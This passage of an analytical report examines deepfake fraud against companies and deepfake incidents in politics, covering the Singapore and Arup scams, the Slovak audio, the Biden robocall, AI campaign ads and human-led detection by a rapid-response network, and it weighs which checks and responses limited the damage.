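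The best-timed recovery happened in Singapore. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) sets out the events by date:

- On March 24, 2025, someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational contacted one of its finance directors on WhatsApp. A supposed lawyer then stressed the need for confidentiality, and the director signed a non-disclosure agreement.
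- On March 25 he joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of the chief executive, which the fraudsters had brought forward by a day.
- On March 26 he sent just over US$499,000 to a local company account that the fraudsters controlled. They moved about $494,000 of it to Hong Kong.
- On March 27 they asked for another $1.4 million. He became suspicious and alerted his bank, HSBC, which told the police.
- On March 28 Hong Kong police froze the $494,000. Singapore police seized the rest.

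In a more elaborate case from May 2026, a businessman received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the secretary to Singapore's cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The Zoom call appeared to include Wong, the president, Canada's foreign minister and someone from the central bank, and ended with a deepfake of Wong acknowledging the businessman's attendance. A supposed lawyer then persuaded him to send money. Fintech News Singapore reports that he had also received a forged letter with Wong's signature that promised repayment within 15 business days. He lost at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million), according to the South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam*.

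The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes flaws in footage the police obtained of the call. Speech did not match the speakers' lips, backgrounds were distorted, and all the sound came through one account. These flaws are much easier to notice afterwards than during a supposed briefing from a head of government. The police also say that Singapore officials never ask anyone on a call to transfer money, which is a simpler test because a person who knows the rule doesn't need to judge the video.

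The table applies the questions about timing and about what would have happened otherwise to all five attempts.

| Attempt | Money sent | What exposed it | Did a response act in time? | Would the money probably have gone otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | US$25.6 million | A check with head office | No, it came after all 15 transfers | The check saved none of the 15 transfers |
| Ferrari, 2024 | None | A personal question | Yes | Unclear, because the executive already had doubts |
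| WPP, 2024 | None | Alert staff | Yes | Unclear |
| Singapore firm, 2025 | US$499,000 | A second demand for money | Yes, police froze the money before the fraudsters moved it on | Almost certainly |
| False prime minister, 2026 | At least US$3.8 million | Not reported | No | No recovery reported |

Other factors contributed to both of the clearer successes. The Ferrari executive had also noticed an odd phone number, photograph and intonation, so he might have refused even without the question about the book. In Singapore, the finance director became suspicious because the fraudsters asked for more money. If they had stopped at the first payment, he might not have called his bank for days.

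### What the fake lawyer is for

Lawyers appear in both Singapore cases, and in a much larger one. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announces charges against three people over frauds worth about $129 million ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Prosecutors allege that the group contacted employees, often in accounts departments, in the name of the chief executive, imitated the executive's voice or face on a call, and then referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom one of the group also impersonated. Lawyers for one of the accused deny the charges, and no court has convicted any of the three.

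One defendant allegedly kept a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", for persuading victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*).

Heaton (2026) explains why this works in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*. The fake lawyer looks like an independent check on the request, and the deal's confidentiality gives the employee a reason to avoid the real checks. Heaton runs a consultancy that sells advice on such matters, but the argument is persuasive because fraudsters would not bother to impersonate a lawyer and demand secrecy if a colleague's opinion posed no danger to them.

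### Checks before the money leaves

Under a call-back rule, staff ring a number the company already holds and the real executive answers, so cloning the executive's voice is not enough. A fraudster would also have to take over the executive's phone line, which is possible but much harder.

The strongest evidence for the rule comes from frauds in which someone made the same check too late. Arup's employee uncovered the fraud by contacting head office. The Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026) describes another case. On April 9, 2026, the chief executive of a Singapore company received a WhatsApp call from a man posing as the chairman of its parent company, who told him to take charge of an acquisition. The company sent US$36.3 million between April 13 and 17. The fraud came to light on April 17, when the chief executive asked the real chairman about the acquisition. Police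 don't say whether the caller used a cloned voice, but the remedy is the same either way. Calling the real chairman on April 9 would very probably have prevented the entire loss.

That case also shows how approval by two people can fail. The chief executive told his chief financial officer to arrange the funding, so two senior people took part, but the second apparently relied on the first. If q is the chance that a fraudster fools the first approver, and r the chance that the second approves once the first has been fooled, then the chance that the payment goes through is

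q × r

Suppose a fraudulent request has a 30% chance of fooling one approver. If a second approver checks it separately and is fooled just as often, the chance of fooling both is 9%. If the second approver simply trusts the first, the chance stays close to 30%, and requiring a second approver adds almost no protection. Heaton therefore recommends that one of the two approvers be someone who did not take the original request. That person should also contact the supposed sender directly, because otherwise both approvers may share the same false belief.

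Personal questions and code words are quicker than a call-back but weaker. Hong Kong police have also suggested asking a caller to turn their head. That would have exposed the recording in the Arup case, but live face-swapping software can follow head movements, so this check is becoming less reliable. A question about something only the real person knows should remain useful for longer, as long as the answer is not in an email account the fraudster has read.

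Payment delays help when employees soon realise their mistake. In the Singapore case of 2025, the finance director realised a day after the transfer. A 24-hour hold on first payments to a new account might have kept the money in the company, but it might also have delayed the second demand, which made him suspicious. A hold would have needed to last up to four days to stop the first payments to the false chairman, and perhaps longer at Arup. Since October 2024, British law has allowed banks to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A company can impose its own delay without such grounds, though some genuine deals would then have to wait.

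No published account suggests that a victim skipped these checks because it had bought a detector, but the accounts give few details about the victims' controls.

### Freezing the money

Police can recover money after it has left the company, but usually only within a few days. The table shows three Singapore cases, one of which involved no synthetic media, and an operation by ten jurisdictions against scams of all kinds.

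| Case | Sent or lost | Frozen or recovered | First payment to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director, March 2025 | US$0.499 million | All | 1 day |
| False chairman, April 2026 | US$36.3 million | About US$20.8 million (57%) | 4 days |
| Email from a false supplier, April 2026 | US$6.6 million | All | 1 day |
| Ten jurisdictions, March to May 2026 | About US$752 million | More than US$161 million (21%) | Not given |

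The fake supplier had switched two letters in an email address. The commodity firm paid on April 29 and heard from the real supplier on April 30. Police in Singapore, Dubai and Oman then worked with the bank to trace the money. Hiru News' *Agencies in S'pore among dozens involved in Interpol anti-fraud operation* reports that they used I-GRIP, Interpol's system for blocking criminal payments across borders.

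In these three cases the alarm came within four days, and all the money was saved in the two where it came soonest. But three cases are too few to establish a rule, and police choose which successes to announce. The 21% figure is a better guide to the usual result, though it is rough because the frozen money may not all come from the cases behind the $752 million. In its statistics for the first half of 2025, the Singapore Police Force uses "recovered" for money that police have frozen but may not yet have returned to victims.

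There is nonetheless good reason to credit freezing with preventing losses, because money left in a criminal's account would almost certainly have disappeared. Police can also freeze it without first establishing whether a voice was synthetic. But they may be too slow. In the false chairman case, the fraudsters had sent about $26.5 million to Hong Kong before Singapore police could act.

### Who pays for the loss

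Reimbursement rules move the loss from the victim to the banks. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to repay people tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals control. The rules cover only consumers, very small businesses and small charities, so they would not cover a firm of Arup's size.

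Losses have not fallen since the rules were introduced. Heaton reports figures from UK Finance, the banking trade body, showing that victims lost £316 million through payments they made themselves in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. Losses might have risen faster without the rules, but a national total can't show whether they would have. There is no such total for call-back rules and second approvals, because companies don't publish which controls they use.

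Based on the same figures, companies should probably put more effort into call-back rules than into deepfake detectors. "CEO fraud", in which someone impersonates an executive, more than doubled but still cost only £3.3 million, about 1% of the £316 million. Fraud with false invoices or changed bank details cost £18.7 million, and a fraudster can commit it with an ordinary email. A call-back rule applies to both kinds of fraud, while a detector could help with, at most, the part of the £3.3 million that involved cloned voices or faces.

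The CEO fraud total may well be incomplete. One British technology company allegedly lost about $11.5 million to the group that US prosecutors charged, well over twice the half-year figure for the whole country.

### Detectors on live calls

A detector that worked during a call would have had time to help in at least one of these cases, because the finance director in Singapore sent the money a day after his Zoom call. Arup's employee also received further instructions by message after the meeting. But the independent evaluations described earlier tested detectors on finished files, and accuracy fell sharply on fakes that had circulated. They didn't measure how well a product works on a compressed phone line, how many seconds of speech it needs, or whether an employee who believes he is talking to his boss will heed a warning.

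Employees also cannot easily check a live call with a public detection site. After the Arup case, experts advised people to upload suspicious videos to free detection sites, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. That advice suits a clip someone has sent, but a participant in a live meeting has no file to upload unless they record it.

False alarms are a further problem, as they are for platforms. If a company takes 100,000 calls a year and its detector wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones, staff would face about four false alarms a working day and would soon learn to ignore the detector's alerts. The company could run the detector only on calls that ask for a payment, and if there were 500 of these a year, it would raise about five false alarms. But staff could instead call back all 500 in about 42 hours a year, at five minutes each,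 without relying on a detector to recognise a fake.

A detector makes the most sense where calling back is impractical, for example at a bank that takes thousands of calls from customers who want to move money. Even there, the bank can send a confirmation request to the customer's registered phone.

### Where the loss estimates come from

Some estimates of deepfake fraud are much larger. *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance* (Ntow, 2025) attributes to Deloitte an estimate that deepfake-enabled fraud cost $12.3 billion in the United States in 2023 and will cost $40 billion by 2027. The first figure can't be for deepfakes alone, because the FBI's complaint centre recorded about $12.5 billion in losses from internet crime of every kind that year, and the title of Deloitte's forecast refers to deepfakes "and other fraud". The second figure is a projection that implies growth of about 34%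 a year from a total that includes other fraud.

Romero-Moreno, in *Deepfake detection in generative AI*, repeats the same two figures and adds average losses of nearly $450,000 for businesses and more than $600,000 in the financial sector. These come from a survey by Regula, which sells identity checks and so benefits from alarm about fakes. A single large loss can also distort averages like these. If one of 57 firms lost as much as Arup did and the other 56 lost nothing, the average would still be about $450,000.

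Counts of deepfake fraud vary widely. A legislator in Hong Kong cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams there in the first quarter of 2024. The government replied that police had received three cases between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024. One explanation is that companies selling identity checks count every attempt their software blocks, while police count only what victims report. The police figure is surely too low, since some victims never learn that a voice was synthetic and others choose not to report it. But it is far smaller than the 20,760 deception cases of all kinds that the Hong Kong government recorded in the first half of 2025.

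### The attempts nobody hears about

ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the group behind the alleged $129 million fraud targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The four losses that Heaton lists average about $6.6 million, and at that average there would be about 20 victims. Reporters probably picked out the larger losses, but even if the average were $500,000, there would be about 260 victims, or roughly 13% of 2,000 targets.

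Most of the attempts therefore failed, and hardly anyone has published why. Some employees probably ignored the first email, and others may have followed a call-back rule without learning that they had stopped a deepfake. The failed attempts that become public involve a famous company and a good story. An employee who asks the caller a personal question about a book makes a better headline than a clerk who asks for the usual form, so press coverage probably gives too much credit to quick-witted employees and too little to routine checks.

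The case for call-backs rests on how they work and on frauds that failed as soon as somebody contacted the real executive. Nobody knows how much money they save. To find out, researchers would need to know how often fraudsters approached companies with and without a call-back rule, and how often the companies in each group paid. Banks and insurers could collect this data by asking business customers about failed attempts as well as losses.

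## What limited the damage from political and news fakes?

A company can delay a payment until someone has checked with the boss by phone, but a fake about an attack, a disaster or a candidate may reach thousands of people before anyone who knows the facts has seen it. The damage then depends largely on how soon someone with direct knowledge speaks up and whether the audience believes them.

The table sets out four incidents in local time. A denial can come from anyone in a position to know.

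| | Pentagon image, May 22, 2023 | Slovak audio, September 28, 2023 | Biden robocall, January 21, 2024 | Lancaster bridge image, December 4, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First known appearance | 8:42 am | 12:05 pm | About 6:15 pm | By 12:30 am |
| First recorded doubt | Not known | About 3:20 pm | By about 8 pm | Not known |
| First denial | Just before 10:30 am | 3:58 pm | That evening, to callers | About 2 am |
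| Detector verdict | None reported | None | After the vote | None reported before the denial |
| Removal | Twitter suspended one account | Partial, still on Telegram | Calls had ended by 7:12 pm | Not known |
| Penalty | None reported | None | $6 million fine, unpaid | None reported |

### An explosion that never happened

*How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion* (Saliba, 2023) reports that a verified Twitter account calling itself a news organisation first posted the Pentagon picture. The picture showed smoke beside a white building that was not the Pentagon. The claim spread widely only after the US stock market opened at 9:30. The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* reports that the account @Deltaone repeated it at 10:06 and the market had fallen 0.26% by 10:10 before recovering. Treasury bonds and gold rose briefly,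 as they tend to when investors are frightened, according to an Associated Press report in the Dumas Clarion.

Just before 10:30, the county fire department said on Twitter that there had been no explosion. Michigan Public (2023) reports that it issued the statement jointly with the Pentagon's protection agency. PolitiFact credits the authorities with debunking the report within 20 minutes. That is roughly right counting from the 10:06 post, but the first post had by then been up for an hour and three-quarters.

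The denial came after the dip, so it cannot have prevented it, though it may have prevented a second one. The accounts do not give precise enough times for the recovery to show whether traders had stopped believing the picture before the denial. Many would soon have noticed that no reporter near the building had seen any smoke.

Twitter used to give blue badges to accounts whose identity it had checked, but it removed this safeguard the month before the fake Pentagon picture spread. It withdrew most of the badges, and nearly all that remained belonged to paying customers, according to Gizmodo. CNN's *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023) describes one account with a badge that shared the picture and falsely claimed a link with Bloomberg News. Samantha Bradshaw, who studies online influence operations, told a Canadian parliamentary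 committee that before a deepfake can spread, someone needs an account that gets past the platform's checks, so much of the defence has little to do with AI. Her testimony is published by openparliament.ca.

A detector might have flagged the fake picture of a fire at the Pentagon, but not a real photograph of another fire presented as the Pentagon, which would have frightened traders just as much. The fire department could say whether the Pentagon was on fire in either case.

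### Two days before Slovakia voted

The Slovak fake was just over two minutes of audio played over still photographs, in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to tell the journalist Monika Tódová how he had bought votes. The International Press Institute, a press freedom group, reconstructed the timeline in *Fake voices of Europe*. Someone created the file at 10:04 am. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posted it on Telegram two hours later, and Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, put it on Facebook at 3:05 pm. A Facebook user sent Tódová the link at about 3:20. Her newspaper, Denník N, called it a hoax at 3:58, and the police issued a general warning about manipulated recordings at 4:41.

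AFP fact-checked the fake audio in the Slovak election without a detector. Robert Barca, a fact-checker at the news agency, knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI audio, according to Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*. He started work at 3:45, asked specialists in technology and influence operations, and listed passages where the intonation sounded unnatural. AFP published its fact-check shortly before 10 pm, and Facebook then labelled the post as false. A good audio detector could have saved several hours.

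Two rules hindered the response to the fake, according to Schneier's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*. Slovakia bars media and politicians from discussing the election in its last 48 hours, which made the fake harder to debunk widely, and Meta's manipulated-media policy covered faked video but not faked audio. Denník N published its denial despite the 48-hour rule. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok blocked or deleted copies after Slovakia's media regulator contacted them, but Marček's post was still on Facebook in November, with its label. In January 2024 a prosecutor declined to open an investigation.

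Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9% of the vote against just under 18% for Progressive Slovakia. Some newspapers asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording played a key role by bringing out disenchanted voters, though it calls its analysis speculative.

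The recording is unlikely to have decided the election. Smer won by about 148,000 votes, and Barca counted more than 100,000 views of the fake, plus 30,000 for one Instagram post. If the recording only brought new voters to Smer, it would have needed to bring in more people than the views he counted. A voter who switches from the runner-up to Smer changes the margin by two votes, so about 74,000 switchers would have been enough, but that is still more than half of those views. Many viewers must have watched more than once, and many followed Harabin or Marček because they already agreed with them.

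A smaller effect could still have mattered, because Fico needed the nationalist party SNS for his majority, and SNS cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by fewer than 19,000 votes. The count of views also leaves out chain emails and private messages. Nobody has shown that the fake swayed that many voters, but this is harder to rule out than the larger claim.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, attribute the Slovak election result to causes other than the deepfake. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, over half believed stories about election manipulation, and pro-Kremlin sites had been active since at least 2010. The result looked like an upset because Šimečka led in the exit polls, but he probably led because Fico's distrustful supporters avoided pollsters. De Nadal and Jančárik still think such fakes can do harm, since counts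 of misinformation tend to miss encrypted messaging and Slovak politicians themselves passed the fake on.

### A false president on the phone

Two days before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, voters received calls in which a voice like Joe Biden's told them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script, and a magician in New Orleans made the recording for $150. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, reconstructed the episode from emails and subpoenas. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a calling company placed 9,581 calls in about an hour.

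Kramer had set the caller ID to show the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state Democratic chair who was running a campaign for Biden. That made the calls more believable, but it also gave confused voters a real person to call. The first phoned her at 6:17 pm. After about ten more calls, she left a restaurant dinner and spent that evening and the next day correcting the message. She complained to the state attorney general on Monday morning. News outlets were covering the calls by then, and the White House confirmed that day that they were fake. Biden won the primary on Tuesday as a write-in candidate.

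These corrections came after the calls but before the vote, so they could still change what people did. It is unclear how many people they reached. Pindrop, a voice security company, later identified ElevenLabs as the tool used to make the recording, which helped to explain the fake but came too late to help voters.

The earliest safeguard that could have worked was a check on the phone number. US carriers must use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to attest digitally that a caller has the right to the displayed number, which gives the call a kind of provenance record. According to CyberScoop, Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the network, had not applied the system properly. If Lingo had checked, the calls might have gone out without Sullivan's number or not at all, regardless of whose voice was on them.

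Investigators traced the calls back through the carriers, and on February 6 the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. Two days later it confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI clones. The penalties came much later:

- In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and tighten its checks on customers.
- In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It counted 3,000 calls that it had verified at $1,000 each, then doubled the sum because of the gravity of the offence. The offence was the false caller ID, so a human impressionist would have earned the same fine.
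- In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. There were 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.
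- Five months after that, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country.

Kramer has refused to pay either the voters or the FCC, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. He says he meant the robocalls to warn the public about AI. Enforcement worked better on the companies, which have businesses to protect. The calling firms and Lingo also settled the voters' lawsuit, according to the League of Women Voters, which brought it.

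### A bridge that had not collapsed

In the Lancaster case, which BBC News reported in December 2025, a picture showing serious damage to a railway bridge circulated after a minor earthquake in north-west England. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, learned of the picture at 12:30 am and stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge. The line fully reopened at about 2 am, and 32 passenger and freight trains were delayed. A BBC journalist put the picture through an AI chatbot, which pointed to areas that might have been altered.

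The harm here was the delay caused by the precaution. A detector could have shortened it only if Network Rail had been willing to send trains over the bridge based on the detector's result, which would be reckless when an error could kill passengers. The inspection was slower, but it showed whether the bridge was safe, and would have done so equally well if the picture had been genuine.

News organisations can rarely inspect the scene of an event, but they can more easily delay publishing pictures of it. The five British outlets that ran AI-made pictures of the Afghan earthquake would have lost very little by waiting ten minutes to check them for a watermark.

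### Advertisements that admit who paid

The fakes in the 2026 midterms posed a different problem because their makers openly put their names to them. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for a Texas Senate seat, ran an advertisement in which an AI-made version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented monologue about God and gender. Talarico accused the campaign of lying.

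The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted these advertisements as the campaign went on. The last row is a later tally from Poynter's journalists, reported by Nieman Lab in November 2026, and its method may differ.

| Counted up to | Videos made at least partly with AI | Spending | No AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | Not given |
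| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 11, 2026 | 220 | More than $137 million | More than 70% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | Not given |

In 2024 the group had found less than $50,000 of such spending, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the October advertisements and 88% of the money.

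Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports that advertisements that did not disclose their use of AI accounted for 78% of spending on AI advertisements in September. Spending averaged about $550,000 for each undisclosed advertisement and $350,000 for each disclosed one, so voters saw the undisclosed ones more often than their number suggests. The true undisclosed share is probably higher, because the group found some of the advertisements by searching for AI disclaimers, and undisclosed ones with subtle AI footage are easy to miss.

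These figures do not measure lawbreaking, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose AI. Many of the videos used it only for harmless images, such as a stock shot of a handshake. According to CNN, Michigan requires campaigns to disclose AI-manipulated media, and Minnesota makes it a crime to spread a deepfake meant to harm a candidate within 90 days of an election. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork of rules for the many ads that did not disclose AI.

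Laws requiring disclosure have not always led to it. New York has such a law, yet Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, ran a 43-second video of an AI-made Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani strolling through a park and making themselves look bad. According to Goldin (2026), *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, small print named his campaign as the sponsor but did not mention AI. The state Democratic Party complained to the election board in August. More than a month later, the Associated Press still described the complaint as an allegation.

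It is unknown whether state laws increased disclosure. The obvious first test would be to compare advertisements that ran in states with a disclosure law to those that ran elsewhere, but the published totals do not separate the two groups. Even a difference would need careful interpretation, because Google and Meta apply their own disclosure rules to political advertisements in every state.

Disclosure might also achieve less than its supporters hope. Clark and Lewandowsky found that about half the viewers who had read a specific warning still relied on a deepfake confession. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Fortune that the advertisements may influence even voters who recognise them as AI. A label tells viewers that Talarico did not say those words, but they still have the picture of the crayon in mind. The targeted candidate's best remedy is probably to answer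 quickly in public, though this takes time the candidate would rather spend on policy.

### Small effects or unseen ones

The best-known evidence for limited effects is Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). The two Princeton computer scientists reviewed every case in Wired magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 they found no intent to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it. They estimated that making the deceptive content without AI, by hiring an actor or an image editor, would have had a modest cost, often no more than a few hundred dollars. They conclude that demand for misinformation matters more than supply, since people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe.

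The review of 78 cases shows that AI had added little that money could not already buy. It does not measure how many votes each case changed, and a database of publicised cases leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. It also covers 2024, before anyone had spent $187 million on AI-made advertisements, although these too could in principle have used actors.

In *Deepfakes and Democracy*, the philosopher Cavedon-Taylor (2025) argues that if deepfakes threatened elections, the damage should have shown by now, as it has for the women in sexual deepfakes. Others reply that the harm builds slowly or awaits better technology. He answers that the technology is already adequate, since cloned voices were good enough to cheat a company out of $243,000 in 2019. He thinks deepfakes make little difference because politics already contains so much spin and lying, and that a more truthful politics would therefore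 be more vulnerable to them.

Cavedon-Taylor's comparison with sexual deepfakes is weaker than it looks, because a victim of those can identify herself, while a voter whose opinion of a candidate has shifted slightly may not know why. He accepts that a fake can damage a candidate by association even when nobody believes it, and that kind of damage is the hardest to trace. A typical opinion poll has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a fake that moved one voter in 200 could decide a close race without any poll detecting it.

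The evidence for the unseen-harm view is weak too. In an October 2026 poll, 43% of voters said that AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). Like Ofcom's poll, it misses everyone who was fooled and never found out. Those who did find out had, by definition, received some kind of correction, and the figure doesn't show whether the ads changed any votes. Less than two weeks before polling day, Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, described the electoral effect as still unknown.

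No fake is known to have decided an election, and a single fake seems unlikely to have a large effect. Thousands of repeated advertisements could still have small effects. Campaigns could test this by showing an advertisement only in randomly chosen districts, but they have little reason to publish the results.

### When the real recording is called fake

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain by dismissing true stories as misinformation. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned of real scandals involving politicians. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story fake. The response either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents.

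Both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician among opponents as well as supporters, and did so more than an apology or silence. The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but had little effect when participants saw video of it. They did not lower general trust in the media.

In these experiments, genuine video therefore still made it harder for politicians to deny the truth. The experiments predate the wide availability of convincing AI video, however, so this effect may have weakened. Genuine video lost some of its influence when Clark and Lewandowsky labelled it a deepfake, although a warning from a neutral source probably persuades more people than a denial from the accused politician.

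Detectors are poorly suited to rebutting such a denial, which requires showing that a file is genuine. Suppose a tool passes every genuine video but also passes two-thirds of the fakes, as Hive did on political videos in the test by Lin and colleagues. Its "genuine" verdict multiplies the odds that a video is real by at most 1 / 0.67, or 1.5. A viewer who thought the video 50% likely to be real should raise that only to 60%. A better tool would provide stronger evidence, but the politician needs only one other tool that labels the video fake, and detectors do sometimes flag genuine footage.

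A signed provenance record is stronger evidence, but the camera has to create it during recording, so nobody can add it after the denial. Anyone who films with such a camera should keep the original file, because platforms often strip the record from copies.

Witnesses refuted the best-known false claim that a real image was fake. When Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd, thousands of people had been there, and reporters had filmed it from several angles. A forger would have had to make all those recordings agree and persuade the crowd to lie. It matters more that the recordings are independent than that there are many of them, since ten copies of one clip are no better than one. Witnesses also need to have little at stake. An accused politician's own denial carries almost no weight, because an innocent person and a guilty one would say the same thing. Šimečka's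 denial was true, but a voter who already distrusted him had no way to tell.

A supposed recording of a private conversation is the hardest kind of case, because there is no crowd, second camera or building to inspect, and only the people accused know what was said. Software that could reliably judge the audio would be most useful there, both for exposing fakes and for confirming real recordings that people call fake.

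## When do detectors help institutions decide, and when do they mislead them?

In April 2023 K. Annamalai, the Tamil Nadu leader of India's ruling party, the BJP, released a 26-second recording in which the state's finance minister, Palanivel Thiagarajan, seemed to accuse members of his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. Thiagarajan called the recording "machine-generated". Annamalai then released a much clearer 56-second clip in which the minister seemed to praise the BJP. Nobody had admitted to making the recordings, so reporters had little to examine except the sound.

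Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) describes what happened when the news site sent both clips to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. The human rights group WITNESS set up the Force in March 2023 to connect journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with forensic experts, who donate their time. In early 2024 it had 15 teams with about 40 experts and mostly helped newsrooms with few tools of their own, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*. The Force is the strongest example of detectors working as part of an institution, because people who know the tools' weaknesses run them and journalists then weigh the results against what else they know.

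### From a leaked recording to a published finding

Three teams tested the clips separately.

| Team | Method | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Expert listening, then its own detector | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic, with 87% confidence from the detector |
| University of Naples Federico II | Comparison with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches | Matched his voice at first, then drifted, perhaps because of noise | Authentic throughout |
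| Reality Defender, a detection company | Its own detectors and expert listening | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The teams' agreement on the second clip is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each team wrongly passes 10% of fakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will pass only about one fake in 1,000. If they share a weakness, such as unfamiliarity with a new voice generator, the figure could be close to one in ten. The Naples team made a shared mistake less likely by measuring how much the voice in each clip differed from the minister's real voice instead of looking for traces of a generator.

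As part of DeepMedia's reasoning, its chief executive said that any text-to-speech system would struggle to produce that southern Indian accent so well. That was a reasonable argument in 2023 but would be a weak one now.

Rest of World reported both the disagreement about the first clip and the agreement about the second. Some of that detail was soon lost. In his TED talk *When AI Can Fake Reality, Who Can You Trust?*, Gregory, the head of WITNESS, described the two clips as one recording that was at least partly real.

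Neither politician's office answered Rest of World's questions. Rest of World didn't report how long the tests took, but Thiagarajan was no longer finance minister when the article appeared, so the finding came too late to affect whether he kept that post.

The Force can work faster. In July 2024 a video circulated of men in Burkinabè army uniforms mutilating a corpse. Human Rights Watch found no copy online before July 23 and published its findings on July 26 (*Burkina Faso*, 2024). By then the Force had found no significant evidence of AI manipulation and a forensic physician had assessed the video. Researchers had also interviewed five people and compared the uniforms and equipment with army footage from state television. The army's chief of staff had already condemned the acts on July 24, so the Force's check mainly protected Human Rights Watch against a later claim that the video was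 fake.

Even three days would be too long just before an election. At 10:58 pm on November 19, 2024, hours before the Indian state of Maharashtra voted, the BJP began posting four recordings that supposedly implicated opposition politicians in fraud. The fact-checking organisation BOOM tested them and reported on polling day that at least three were AI voice clones (Niranjankumar, 2024, *BJP posts fake AI audio clips of Sule and Patole*).

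### Who gets a usable answer

WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* reports that some of the most advanced detectors gave no reliable result in 36% of the Force's cases, and that experts used other methods, such as examining metadata or related accounts, in 33%. Of all the files, 64% were audio, 31% video and 5% images. Journalists send the Force the cases they cannot solve themselves, so these figures don't measure how well detectors work in general. The Force's accuracy is also hard to calculate, because many leaked recordings are never confirmed or refuted by a confession or an original.

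Detectors fail more often for people whose languages and faces are scarce in the training data. When a leaked clip seemed to show a former Cambodian prime minister ordering an assassination, some tools could not analyse it because they did not support Khmer (anlen, 2025, *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*). Human experts don't always solve this problem. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025), some of the Force's experts say they had to rely entirely on the tools when they did not know the local language, so they could not spot false results. However, a native Spanish linguist helped confirm a recording of Bolivia's former president Evo Morales.

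In Ghana's 2024 election campaign, a vice-presidential candidate promised to return excavators that the state had seized from small-scale miners, and his team then said the video was doctored. Journalists had recordings from several angles in which his words were the same, but the broadcaster GHOne lacked the tools for a forensic analysis. It consulted two sign-language interpreters about the interpreter on stage, and they disagreed. Four of the Force's teams found no sign of AI manipulation, and the candidate's team then went quiet, according to Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025). The independent recordings were probably sufficient proof, but the Force added the authority of outside experts whom the campaign could not easily accuse of bias.

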